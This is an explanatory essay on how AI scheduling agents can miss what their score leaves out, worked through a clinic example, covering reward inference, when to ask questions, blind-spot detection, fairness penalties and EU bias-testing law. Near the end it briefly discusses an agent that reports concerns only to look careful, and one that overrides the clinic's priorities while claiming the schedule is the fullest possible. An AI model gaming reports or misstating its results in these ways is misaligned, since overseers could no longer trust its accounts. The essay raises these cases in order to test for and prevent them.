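The strength of the objection depends on what had to be foreseeable. Negligence requires foresight of the kind of harm, not of every detail. Anyone could have predicted that ranking patients by attendance would count against those with poor transport, especially after surveys like that of Cochran and colleagues. That should be enough for negligence, even though nobody could have predicted which 100 patients the agent would choose.

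Some obstacles are more obscure, such as a village whose only bus doesn't run on Thursdays. A supplier in another country could not be expected to know about it, and a careful clinic might miss it too. If so, nobody was at fault, even under an objective standard. The patient who can't come on Thursdays could then rely only on liability that doesn't require fault, if any applies.

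## How an agent can find out what is missing and when it should ask

Suppose the clinic's manager is willing to answer questions. An agent that is certain its job is to maximise kept appointments will still never ask him whether the bus riders matter, because his answer cannot raise its score. It expects 90 kept appointments from the all-driver schedule, and that schedule would still score 90 if he said that riders matter a great deal.

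The same agent may ask about facts such as the bus times. If riders might attend better than drivers at some hour, knowing the bus times could help it raise the number of kept appointments above 90. But once it learned that riders attend 90% of late appointments, the same as drivers, it would have no further reason to ask about the bus times. An agent has no reason to ask what the score leaves out unless it has some doubt about the score itself.

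### Treating the score as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to build in that doubt. The agent treats its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets that reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never considers that the robot might meet lava. On those maps, a reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as hers, so her reward is not evidence that she doesn't mind the robot driving into lava.

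Formally, a reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(ξ), where ξ is the agent's path through the world. Let w* be the weights the designer really wants, w̃ the weights she wrote down, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation covers the paths an agent would take in M̃ if it pursued w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. In other words, she is likely to write a reward that works well by her own standards in the environment she is thinking about. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

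Suppose the clinic manager chose his score when there were 200 slots for 200 patients. Everyone got an appointment, so a score that also penalised an access gap would have led to the same schedule. Then the clinic loses half its doctors and has only 100 slots. The agent has no grounds to infer from the old score that the manager would accept a schedule without riders. That inference would be much more reasonable if he had chosen the score when slots were already short and had seen how it affected the riders.

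Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps where 5% of the ground was lava. Their agent drove into lava much less often than one that optimized the reward as written. Both agents did worse when software first sorted the ground into the designer's categories, because the software could classify lava as the target. The clinic's lookup tool has a similar fault, since it replaces the fact that a person can't arrive by nine with a score of 0.7.

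The method assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, as a follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states explicitly. But a manager who has never thought about bus riders may have no view until somebody asks him. Even a perfect inference would reveal only what he wants, which may differ from what the clinic owes its patients.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent now assigns a probability of 0.3 to the clinic also caring about the access gap. If the clinic does care, leaving out the riders is as bad as losing 10 kept appointments. Based on its tool, the agent expects 90 kept appointments from the all-driver schedule and 85 from the proportional schedule, which includes 25 riders.

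| | Only kept appointments count (chance 0.7) | The gap counts too (chance 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book only drivers | 90 | 80 | 87 |
| Book 25 riders | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Ask, then book accordingly | 90 | 85 | 88.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to book only drivers. Asking raises the expected value by 1.5 kept appointments, so the agent should ask if the staff time or delay involved is worth less than that.

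If p is the chance that the clinic cares about the gap, asking is worth 5p when p is below a half and 5(1 − p) when it is above. The value peaks at 2.5 when p is a half and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. An agent that is sure the clinic cares can therefore book the riders without asking.

The value of asking also depends on how much harm the gap could do. At p = 0.01, the question is worth only 0.05 on these figures, but it would be worth 0.95 if the gap were as bad as 100 lost appointments. The value also grows if the answer can be reused. A question worth 1.5 for one schedule is worth 18 if the answer holds for a year of monthly schedules.

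Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not have their agent ask questions, though they expected questions to be key in future. They also rejected planning for the average of the possible rewards, because an agent that does this acts as if it were certain that the average is the true reward. In the first row of the table, for example, the agent is unsure about the riders but books the same schedule as an agent that is sure.

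Their agent instead chose the plan with the best worst case. In the table, that means booking 25 riders, since 85 is better than 80. This kind of agent is cautious even when it doesn't need to be. It would give up five kept appointments even if the gap was very unlikely to matter, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it would avoid lava.

The worst case also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the clinic describes the same preference as a bonus of 10 for closing the gap instead of a penalty of 10 for leaving it open. The worst case is now 90 for booking only drivers and 85 for including riders, so an agent that guards against the worst case leaves the riders out. The value of asking is 1.5 under either description, which is a good reason to ask instead.

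Asking about facts may be even better. If the agent asks when riders can get to the clinic and then gives 25 of them late appointments, it can expect 90 kept appointments and no gap. That schedule is at least as good as any other, whatever the clinic values, so the agent no longer has to ask about those values. The trade-off would remain in the second town.

All of this assumes that the agent has thought of the access gap and given it a probability. An agent that has never considered bus riders would not have the 0.3 probability to enter in the table.

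### Noticing errors that the agent cannot see

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, review how agents can learn about harms that their designers did not anticipate. They point out that an agent can observe a side effect without recognising it as one. For example, a robot may register a scratch it has left on a wall without any information that scratches are bad. If a person will provide feedback, the robot may only need to observe the conditions that lead to scratches. To identify the harm on its own, it would need much broader knowledge of the world.

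In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) look for a trained agent's blind spots using a limited number of judgements by an observer who can see what the agent can't. They define a blind spot as a situation, as the agent sees it, that matches at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable. The observer either performs the task while the agent compares its own choices with the observer's, or watches the agent and corrects it.

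Suppose some of the clinic's patients with a rate of 0.7 take the bus, and others forget their appointments. A receptionist reviewing the agent's schedule objects when it turns away a bus rider but not when it turns away a forgetful patient. Their records are identical, so the agent receives conflicting judgements about the same description. One valid objection is enough to show that the records omit something relevant. The agent can't conclude that nothing is missing just because the receptionist has accepted many of its decisions, since the next patient with the same record may be different.

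The method first estimates how noisy the judgements are and combines them into one label for each description. It then trains a classifier to predict which other descriptions are likely to be blind spots, and the agent asks for help when it meets one of these. At the clinic, the agent would learn to check before turning away anyone with a record near 0.7, though it still wouldn't identify the bus as the reason.

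The classifier works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. If the patient whose village has no bus on Thursdays has always booked other days, her attendance record is 0.9, and the agent can't distinguish her from a patient who drives until it gives her a Thursday appointment.

The kind of feedback also strongly affects how well an agent learns to predict its blind spots. In one experiment, an agent had to catch falling fruit but could not see that some of it was bad. The researchers scored its predictions from 0 to 1, penalising both missed blind spots and false alarms. When the observer objected only to serious errors, the agent scored 0.52 on new situations after learning from corrections and at most 0.27 after learning from demonstrations. Good players stay away from bad fruit, so watching them told the agent little about what happens close to it. Similarly, an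 agent watching a receptionist who always gives riders late slots would never see what goes wrong with early ones.

In a second game, an agent that never asked for help scored about −316, and one that always asked scored about 13. An agent that learned from corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125, closing about 58% of that gap. One version that learned from demonstrations asked 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking.

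### Corrections that no known feature explains

People sometimes correct an agent for reasons it has no way to represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot carrying a cup. A person keeps pushing its arm down because she wants the cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include height. A standard learning method would pick the item on the robot's list that best fits her pushes, and so learn something she didn't mean.

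Their method also estimates how well the best explanation fits. It assumes the probability of a correction is proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the cost of the result under a given hypothesis about what she wants. A high β means her corrections make sense under that hypothesis, and a β near zero means they look random. If β is low for every hypothesis, the robot has probably not understood her, so it changes its behaviour very little.

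The clinic manager might keep taking late slots from drivers and giving them to patients with an attendance rate of 0.7. An agent that knows only attendance rates can't explain this, because he would leave the drivers in those slots if he valued high rates, and would give the other patients early slots too if he preferred low ones. The agent's low confidence in both explanations is a sign that he is responding to something outside the records.

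But it could also mean that he is careless. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in a person's input, and that the problem gets worse as the list of possible explanations grows. Suppose the agent also knows patients' addresses, and most riders live on the estate at the end of the line. A rule that favours the estate would explain most of his corrections quite well, so the agent might learn it and continue to leave out riders who live elsewhere. More corrections would eventually expose the mistake.

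Once the agent suspects that a feature is missing, it can ask a person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), people guided a robot from places where the missing feature was strong to places where it was weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) keeps the robot's motion fixed and has the person move an object instead, so only the object can explain the difference. The manager could similarly show the agent two patients who differ only in how they travel, and book them differently.

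*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before this, because a feature that seems missing may only be out of date. The robot in the paper had learned to keep away from a laptop, but only where the laptop stood during training. When someone moved the laptop and then pushed the robot away from it, none of the robot's features explained the push. The method shifts the robot's path back by the distance the laptop moved and checks each feature again. If one of them now explains the push, the robot updates that feature. If none does, it asks the person to teach it a new one.

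The clinic would face this problem if the bus company changed its timetable. An agent that had learned to avoid booking bus riders before ten might only need to learn the new time, and asking the manager to explain buses from scratch would waste his effort. But the evidence for the method is slight. Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated it in a simulation with two objects. They assume that each correction concerns one feature, and someone has to manually set the threshold for a good enough explanation.

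These methods also depend on somebody checking the schedule. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, the agent took the observer's silence to mean that its action was acceptable. A manager who approved every schedule without reading it would teach the agent that leaving out the riders was acceptable.

### Finding gaps in what people demonstrate

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way for a robot to find possible omissions before anyone corrects it. When people care about a feature and attend to it, they tend to handle it consistently. If ten demonstrations all keep a coffee cup upright but pass a laptop at very different distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot cannot tell which from these ten, so it names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

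The method determines what counts as a lot of variation from simulations in which a feature either did or did not matter. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved what it learned by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible results. The results got worse by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. These differences are small, and the test favoured the method because the researchers had told participants everything that mattered and the robot always named the right feature.

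The clinic's agent could apply the method to the receptionist's old schedules. If the number of riders varied widely from week to week while attendance stayed steady, the agent would ask how to treat riders. But if she had never booked a rider, the number would be zero every week. The agent would take this consistency as a sign that she had taken riders into account, so it could miss the worst form of exclusion.

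### Choosing which features to ask about

An agent with a list of uncertain features still has to decide which ones are worth asking about. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers an agent that knows which features of the world it may change, which it must leave alone, and which it is unsure about. The agent leaves the uncertain features alone until someone gives it permission to change them.

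The agent first discards questions that could not affect its plans. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. On the way it might dirty a carpet, move either of two boxes or open a door, so these effects are worth asking about. A third box is never on its best route, whatever the answers to the other questions, so the robot doesn't ask about it.

Next, the agent compares the remaining questions by their maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by asking that question instead of a better one. Suppose all the clinic's slots are early, and patients keep 80 appointments under the agent's current schedule. Offering late slots would raise this to 90, and offering some telephone appointments would raise it to 86. The manager will answer only one question.

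If the agent asks about telephone appointments, the worst case is that he says no but would have agreed to open late, a loss of 90 − 80 = 10. If it asks about opening late, the worst case is that he says no but would have allowed telephone appointments, a loss of 86 − 80 = 6. It should therefore ask about opening late. Unlike the value calculation, this comparison doesn't require a probability for each answer, so the agent can use it when it has no basis for estimating one.

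In 1,500 simulated trials, the method found the same questions as an exhaustive search but with less computation. Its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was largest when the agent could ask about only a few of many relevant features. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh looked for the fewest questions an agent could ask to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

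However, the agent has to start with a complete list of features and an accurate model of how its actions affect them. If nobody has put bus travel on the list, the agent will never ask about it. The agent also asks permission only for changes, so if riders had no appointments last month and have none this month, it will not ask about that.

### Why penalising change is not enough

Another approach needs no list because it penalises the agent for disturbing the world, whether or not anyone has said the disturbance is bad. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how far an agent has cut off states it could have reached from some baseline, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures how much the agent has changed its ability to pursue other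 goals.

These penalties are a sensible way to stop a robot from breaking vases. But Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the usual baselines ignore human preferences, so they may penalise every side effect, good or bad. Penalising good side effects can protect an unjust arrangement that predates the agent.

Suppose every slot went to a driver last month, and the clinic now deducts 0.1 points for each slot that goes to a different kind of patient. Repeating the all-driver schedule still scores 90. Giving 25 late slots to riders would lead to just as many kept appointments but score 87.5. The penalty breaks the tie between the two schedules, so the agent leaves the riders out.

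The more refined measures avoid that mistake but may miss the exclusion entirely. An agent that leaves out the riders in March can still book them in April, so it has lost none of its own options. If the baseline is doing nothing, the exclusion also shows no effect, because the riders would have had no appointments anyway. But a rider who has gone months without seeing a doctor may have lost a good deal, even though the agent's options are unchanged.

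Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a method by Shah and colleagues that infers what people want from the state of the world before the agent acts, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that somebody has been careful with it. But the state of the world reflects the preferences of whoever had the power to arrange it. Bus riders did not have that power, and years of appointment books without them would suggest, by the same logic, that somebody wanted them kept out.

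### Too many questions

An agent could avoid most of these problems by asking about everything, but people would soon stop paying attention. Zhang and colleagues reject this option as unbearably tedious for the user. Merker and colleagues warn that asking about many features when only a few matter makes the answers worse.

False alarms are a bigger problem when real omissions are rare. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 decisions leave out something important. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will lead the agent to ask 16 useful questions and 98 useless ones. With only 14% of the questions useful, the manager may dismiss a useful one out of habit. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would cut the useless questions to about 10, though the detector might still miss four omissions.

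Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for asking when mistakes would do more harm than questions. The clinic could let its agent move a routine appointment by ten minutes without checking, but require it to ask before turning away a patient who has waited three months.

Most of these methods come from robots and simple games. Language-model agents have the advantage of being able to ask in ordinary words and use general knowledge to suggest what might matter. Merker and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.2, a description of the coffee task and eight features, and had it pick out those that a typical person would consider necessary. With this filter, their method did at least as well as choosing features at random in every comparison. But the coffee task is an easy test, because a laptop and a person obviously matter more to a robot carrying coffee than a fork or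 an apple does. If a model classed bus travel as irrelevant to scheduling, the filter would remove the question the clinic needed the agent to ask.

How often a model asks for more information is a poor measure of whether it can detect an incomplete task. The models in AgentFairBench differed widely in how often they asked, but the applications were not missing anything relevant, so their requests were closer to false alarms than to detections. A better test would give a model complete and incomplete versions of the same task. A model that asked in half of each would be no better than chance at telling them apart, while one that asked in 60% of the incomplete versions and 5% of the complete ones would be useful.

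What an agent asks, and whom, may matter as much as how often it asks. A manager can say what he wants from the schedule, but he may not know about the buses, and his answer doesn't settle what the riders are owed. A patient usually knows what keeps her away. The agent could ask everyone who requests an appointment, "Are there any times when you couldn't get here?" At ten seconds each, 200 patients would take a total of about 33 minutes to answer. The agent could ask this without having thought of buses, and it could also learn about the patient who can't come on Thursdays.

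## What designers can change in tools, rewards and tests

If a patient tells the clinic's agent that she can't arrive before nine, her answer is useful only if the booking system has somewhere to store it. Otherwise, next month's lookup will return 0.7 again. Even a stored answer may not change the schedule if using it doesn't improve the agent's score.

### A better lookup tool

The original tool returned one attendance rate per patient. A redesigned tool could give the agent this information about a typical bus rider, along with two new functions.

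| What the tool provides | Example |
|---|---|
| Appointments kept, by time of day | Early: 5 of 10. Late: 9 of 10 |
| Reasons for missed appointments | Transport: 5. Other: 1 |
| Access gap in the draft schedule | 67 percentage points |
| An action for reporting a concern | A message to a named manager, with the draft attached |

The record still adds up to 14 kept appointments out of 20, or 0.7, but now the agent can see that late slots suit this patient. Counts are better than rates here because one kept appointment out of two is much weaker evidence than 50 out of 100. Counts also distinguish a patient who has missed every early appointment from one who has never had any.

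The reasons for missed appointments help the clinic choose a remedy. A patient who forgets appointments may need a reminder, while a patient without a bus needs a later slot. A short list of reasons is enough, and it keeps diagnoses out of the agent's view.

Before patients receive their appointments, the manager can see from the access gap next to the draft that riders are missing, without counting all 100 bookings.

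An agent that can only book and cancel has no way to report the problem. Designers should add a reporting action with fields for the affected patients and the records the agent relied on. Using it shouldn't reduce the agent's score, since even a deduction as small as the earlier one for text messages could discourage an agent from reporting anything.

### An auditor that knows more than the agent

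The separate auditor proposed earlier could be a program that measures the gap between the shares of disabled and other patients who get a slot, without telling the agent who is disabled. The agent submits a draft as a list of patient numbers, and the auditor matches them with confidential records and returns only the gap. In the earlier example, 25% of disabled patients and 56% of the others got a slot, so the auditor would return 31 percentage points.

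The auditor must limit how often it reports the gap. If it updated the gap after every booking, the agent and anyone who read its log could work out which patients were disabled. With 40 disabled patients and 160 others, booking a disabled patient lowers the gap by 2.5 percentage points, and booking anyone else raises it by about 0.6.

To prevent this, the auditor could accept only complete drafts, limit how many the agent may submit, and round the gap to the nearest ten points. Rounding would hide small gaps from the agent, but the auditor could still give a manager the exact figure.

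### What EU law allows

An auditor that tracks disability has to hold health data. EU law places health data in special categories, along with data on ethnic origin and some other matters, and organisations may process such data only on specific legal grounds. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, originally provided a ground for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that supply AI for certain sensitive uses.

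The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened this permission. Its preamble states that an organisation using a high-risk system can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. The law therefore replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which covers providers and users of AI systems, high-risk or not. A clinic that bought its scheduling agent could rely on Article 4a.

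In the official text, the European Union allows this processing only where it is strictly necessary, and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
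- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions fit an auditing program inside the clinic better than a service that sends patients' records to an outside company. The deletion rule is awkward for continuous monitoring, because a clinic that fixes a gap in January and deletes the data may have to collect them again when the bus timetable changes in March.

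The article permits users such as the clinic to test for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but their main duties begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The permission already applies, so providers can start testing before those dates.

Patients may reasonably worry that a clinic will collect sensitive data for one purpose and keep them for another. The EU's data protection authorities raised a similar concern in January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, recommended that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The clinic could partly avoid the problem by using Article 4a only for disability and measuring the gap for bus riders under ordinary data protection rules, since taking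 the bus is not a special category of data.

### Putting a price on the gap

Better information doesn't determine how the agent should act on it. When there are late slots, schedules with and without riders still tie at 90. One way to break the tie is to subtract a penalty of λ times the access gap from the score, where λ is a number.

The size of λ matters more when every slot is early. If r riders get a slot, where r is at most 25, patients keep 90 − 0.4r appointments. The gap between drivers' and riders' rates, written as a fraction, is

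(100 − r)/150 − r/50 = (100 − 4r)/150.

The agent's score is therefore

90 − 0.4r − λ(100 − 4r)/150.

Each additional rider reduces kept appointments by 0.4 and the penalty by 4λ/150. These amounts are equal when λ is 15. Below 15, the best schedule has no riders, and above 15 it has 25. At λ = 14, the all-driver schedule scores 80.7 and the proportional one scores 80. At λ = 16, the all-driver schedule scores 79.3 and the proportional one still scores 80.

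A manager who raised λ from 1 to 14 would see no change in the bookings and might conclude that penalties don't work. Squaring the gap before multiplying it makes the bookings respond more gradually. With a weight of 30 on the squared gap, for example, the best schedule has 16 riders.

When late slots are available, a tiny penalty is enough. Even if the text messages needed to book 25 riders lower the score by 0.025 points, booking them is worthwhile at any λ above 0.0375.

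Setting λ at 15 makes closing a 67-point gap worth ten kept appointments. People will disagree about that trade-off, which is a good reason not to let the agent choose λ. The agent can calculate what would be lost under each option and show the manager the figures. The clinic should then decide on λ openly, after hearing from some riders, because they, unlike the manager, could lose appointments if λ is too low.

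### A penalty during training

La Malfa and colleagues built a penalty of this kind into PPO, a common method of training agents by trial and error that changes their behaviour in small steps. Their version, Fair-PPO, subtracts λ times

α|Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + β|V̄₁ − V̄₀|

from the quantity that training tries to increase. Ḡ₁ and Ḡ₀ are the average total rewards of people with and without a sensitive attribute in the last round. V̄₁ and V̄₀ are the average rewards that the software predicts for the two groups from now on. The weights α and β determine how much past and expected gaps count.

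Besides the resource-collecting game, they tested the method in a simulated hospital with 300 patients a day, some of whom had impaired mobility and needed an escort. One agent sent patients to wards, another assigned escorts, and a third moved doctors between wards. The table gives average results over 500 simulated days. Disparity is the difference in reward between patients with and without an impairment. SOTO and FEN are two earlier methods for training fair agents.

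| Method | Patients treated per day | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.25, β = 0.25) | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.25, β = 0.5) | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |

The fairest setting reduced the disparity by 22%, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. Another setting reduced it by 3% with almost no drop in patients treated, and a third made it slightly worse. SOTO had a larger disparity than plain PPO, but its hospital treated more than twice as many patients, so many patients with impairments might prefer it.

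The penalty may not explain the whole drop from 105.9 to 68.7 patients. In a second set of results, which compares patients of similar priority, plain PPO treated only 63.9 patients a day. Plain PPO has no penalty, so changing the measure of fairness should not affect it. This suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. La Malfa and colleagues caution against basing policy directly on their findings.

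A gap can also shrink because everyone does badly. In the resource-collecting game, FEN had the lowest disparity of all the methods, but its agents ate berries until none were left, and average rewards fell sharply. A clinic that used a penalty should therefore report how many patients from each group come in, as well as the difference between the groups.

The hospital experiment supports separating the auditor from the agent. The software calculated the penalty centrally from patients' impairments, which were not among the three agents' listed inputs. The agent that assigned escorts dealt only with impaired patients, so it effectively had this information already. Training can therefore push agents towards closing a gap between groups that they can't directly observe, but only if something they do observe is related to it.

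### Limits instead of penalties

The clinic could instead set a hard limit, such as a gap of at most ten percentage points. If every slot is early, the agent must then book at least 22 riders, and patients keep 81.2 appointments.

A limit still works when circumstances change. If the early buses got worse and riders attended only 30% of early appointments, each slot given to a rider would mean 0.6 fewer kept appointments, instead of 0.4 fewer. The penalty would then have to exceed 22.5 to have any effect, so an agent with λ = 16 would go back to excluding every rider. Under the limit, 22 riders would still get slots.

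But the agent must meet a limit no matter how many appointments that wastes. During a bus strike, when no rider can reach the clinic, it could meet the limit by booking 22 riders, and the gap would look acceptable even though those 22 slots were wasted. If the clinic measured kept appointments instead of bookings, the agent could meet the limit only by giving slots to at most 16 drivers, so at least 84 slots would produce no visit. An agent with a penalty of 16 instead of a limit would book the drivers, which is better for attendance but does nothing for the riders.

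A sensible compromise would be to set a limit but have the agent stop and ask the manager if meeting it would reduce the number of kept appointments by more than, say, 12. The manager could then offer telephone consultations. The figure of 12 is also a value judgement, but a manager can understand it without knowing what λ means.

### Groups that nobody named

Penalties and limits both require someone to decide which groups to compare, and measuring one group can draw attention away from another. Suppose that 30 of the riders live in town and attend 60% of early appointments, while 20 live in villages and attend 35%. Their average is still 50%. If every slot is early and the clinic sets a high enough penalty on the riders' gap, the agent will give 25 slots to riders from town and none to those from the villages. Patients will keep 82.5 appointments, and the measured gap will be zero despite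 this exclusion.

The villagers had no slots before the penalty either, but now the manager has a figure of zero to reassure him. The 25 slots also come from drivers, and if the drivers' records differed slightly, the agent would take slots from those with the lowest attendance, perhaps people who care for a sick relative.

The clinic could measure more groups, but with 200 patients, many of the groups would contain only two or three people. It would help to keep a list of everyone who has asked for an appointment and gone six months without one, because the list would include the villagers even if nobody had thought to treat them as a group.

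### Developers' rules of conduct

Most clinics will buy a language model instead of training one, so the developer's rules also affect how their agents behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to act. To reduce the impact of mistakes, it recommends controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. An agent that followed this advice would tell the manager if it noticed the riders' exclusion.

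Under the same document, a model should obey users and developers, except when specific categories of instruction call for a refusal or a safer answer. Its examples of harmful instructions concern self-harm and violence. An ordinary request to fill a clinic's schedule seems unlike these, so the riders would probably depend on the manager receiving the warning and acting on it. In a later post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that AI should be "fair, safe, and freely available", but the passage goes on to discuss who gets to use AI, not how an agent divides appointments among patients.

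Anthropic publishes a similar document for its Claude models. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi quotes a rule that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

This rule bears on whether an agent should settle disputed questions of fairness by itself. Suppose every slot is early and the agent books 25 riders because it thinks the clinic's priorities are wrong. If it presents the result as the fullest schedule possible, it breaks the rule, even if its motives are good. If it admits that it has not maximised attendance, it complies, but to serve the clinic it should also give its reasons, because otherwise the manager will not know about the buses.

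Neither company promises that its models will always follow these documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals, and the January 2026 edition adds that some specialised models don't fully fit it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for how well models follow OpenAI's rules, which it calls a "north star". A clinic would still need its own test, because moral instructions can lose their effect among pages of operating detail, as they did in the tractor game.

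### Three versions of the same clinic

To find out where an agent fails, the clinic can extend the earlier test with an unmentioned bus to three simulated environments, which differ only in how the riders' difficulty appears:

- **Shown:** every lookup returns attendance by time of day and reasons for missed appointments.
- **Discoverable:** lookups return only the overall rate, but the agent can open patients' notes and the bus timetable.
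- **Absent:** the agent can get nothing except the overall rate.

The patients, slots and instructions are the same as in the earlier test. The order of the patient list might decide ties, so the clinic should shuffle it between runs and use the same set of orders in all three environments.

The clinic uses the tool log, the agent's messages and the finished schedule to record separately whether the agent noticed the problem, whether it reported it, and the size of the access gap. A single fairness score would hide useful differences. For example, an agent that leaves out the riders but warns the manager gives him a chance to correct the schedule, unlike one that leaves them out silently.

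The average number of riders with slots can help to identify the cause of a failure. These are invented results for four agents.

| Shown | Discoverable | Absent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | Uses the information but doesn't look for it |
| 17 | 17 | 0 | Finds the information but doesn't care who gets the late slots |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | Finds the information and uses it to include riders |
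| 25 | 25 | 25 | Gives patients with poor records a share whatever the reason |

The clinic could help the first agent by including the information in every lookup result. The second agent needs a different score or clearer instructions. The fourth agent may be treating patients fairly, but its schedules are not evidence that it noticed the buses.

The lottery that gives riders about 17 late slots on average would give them between 11 and 22 in roughly 95% of runs, so one schedule with 22 riders in late slots proves little. Over 25 runs, the lottery's average would usually be between 15.5 and 18, so an average of 22 would be good evidence that the agent was favouring riders.

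An agent's reports also vary between runs. If an agent warned the manager in 12 of 20 runs when the information was shown and 6 of 20 when it was discoverable, the difference could still be due to chance. With 60 and 30 warnings in 100 runs each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Both conditions in a comparison should have the same number of runs, to avoid the error that Morla and colleagues found in their early draft.

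An agent may also learn to report concerns just to appear careful, especially if its developer rewards it for raising them. The absent version helps detect this because it gives the agent no evidence about buses. The agent could still legitimately point out that patients with low attendance have no slots and ask why their attendance is low. But if it blames transport in 90% of runs without the bus information and 95% of runs with it, it is probably repeating a stock paragraph. The clinic should therefore check each report against the records instead of rewarding the agent for how many it writes.

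To choose which feature to hide in the next test, the clinic could ask patients who recently missed an appointment what kept them away, then build the test around an answer that surprises the staff. The engineer who built the lookup tool shouldn't choose the feature, because the tool probably already has a field for any obstacle she thought of.
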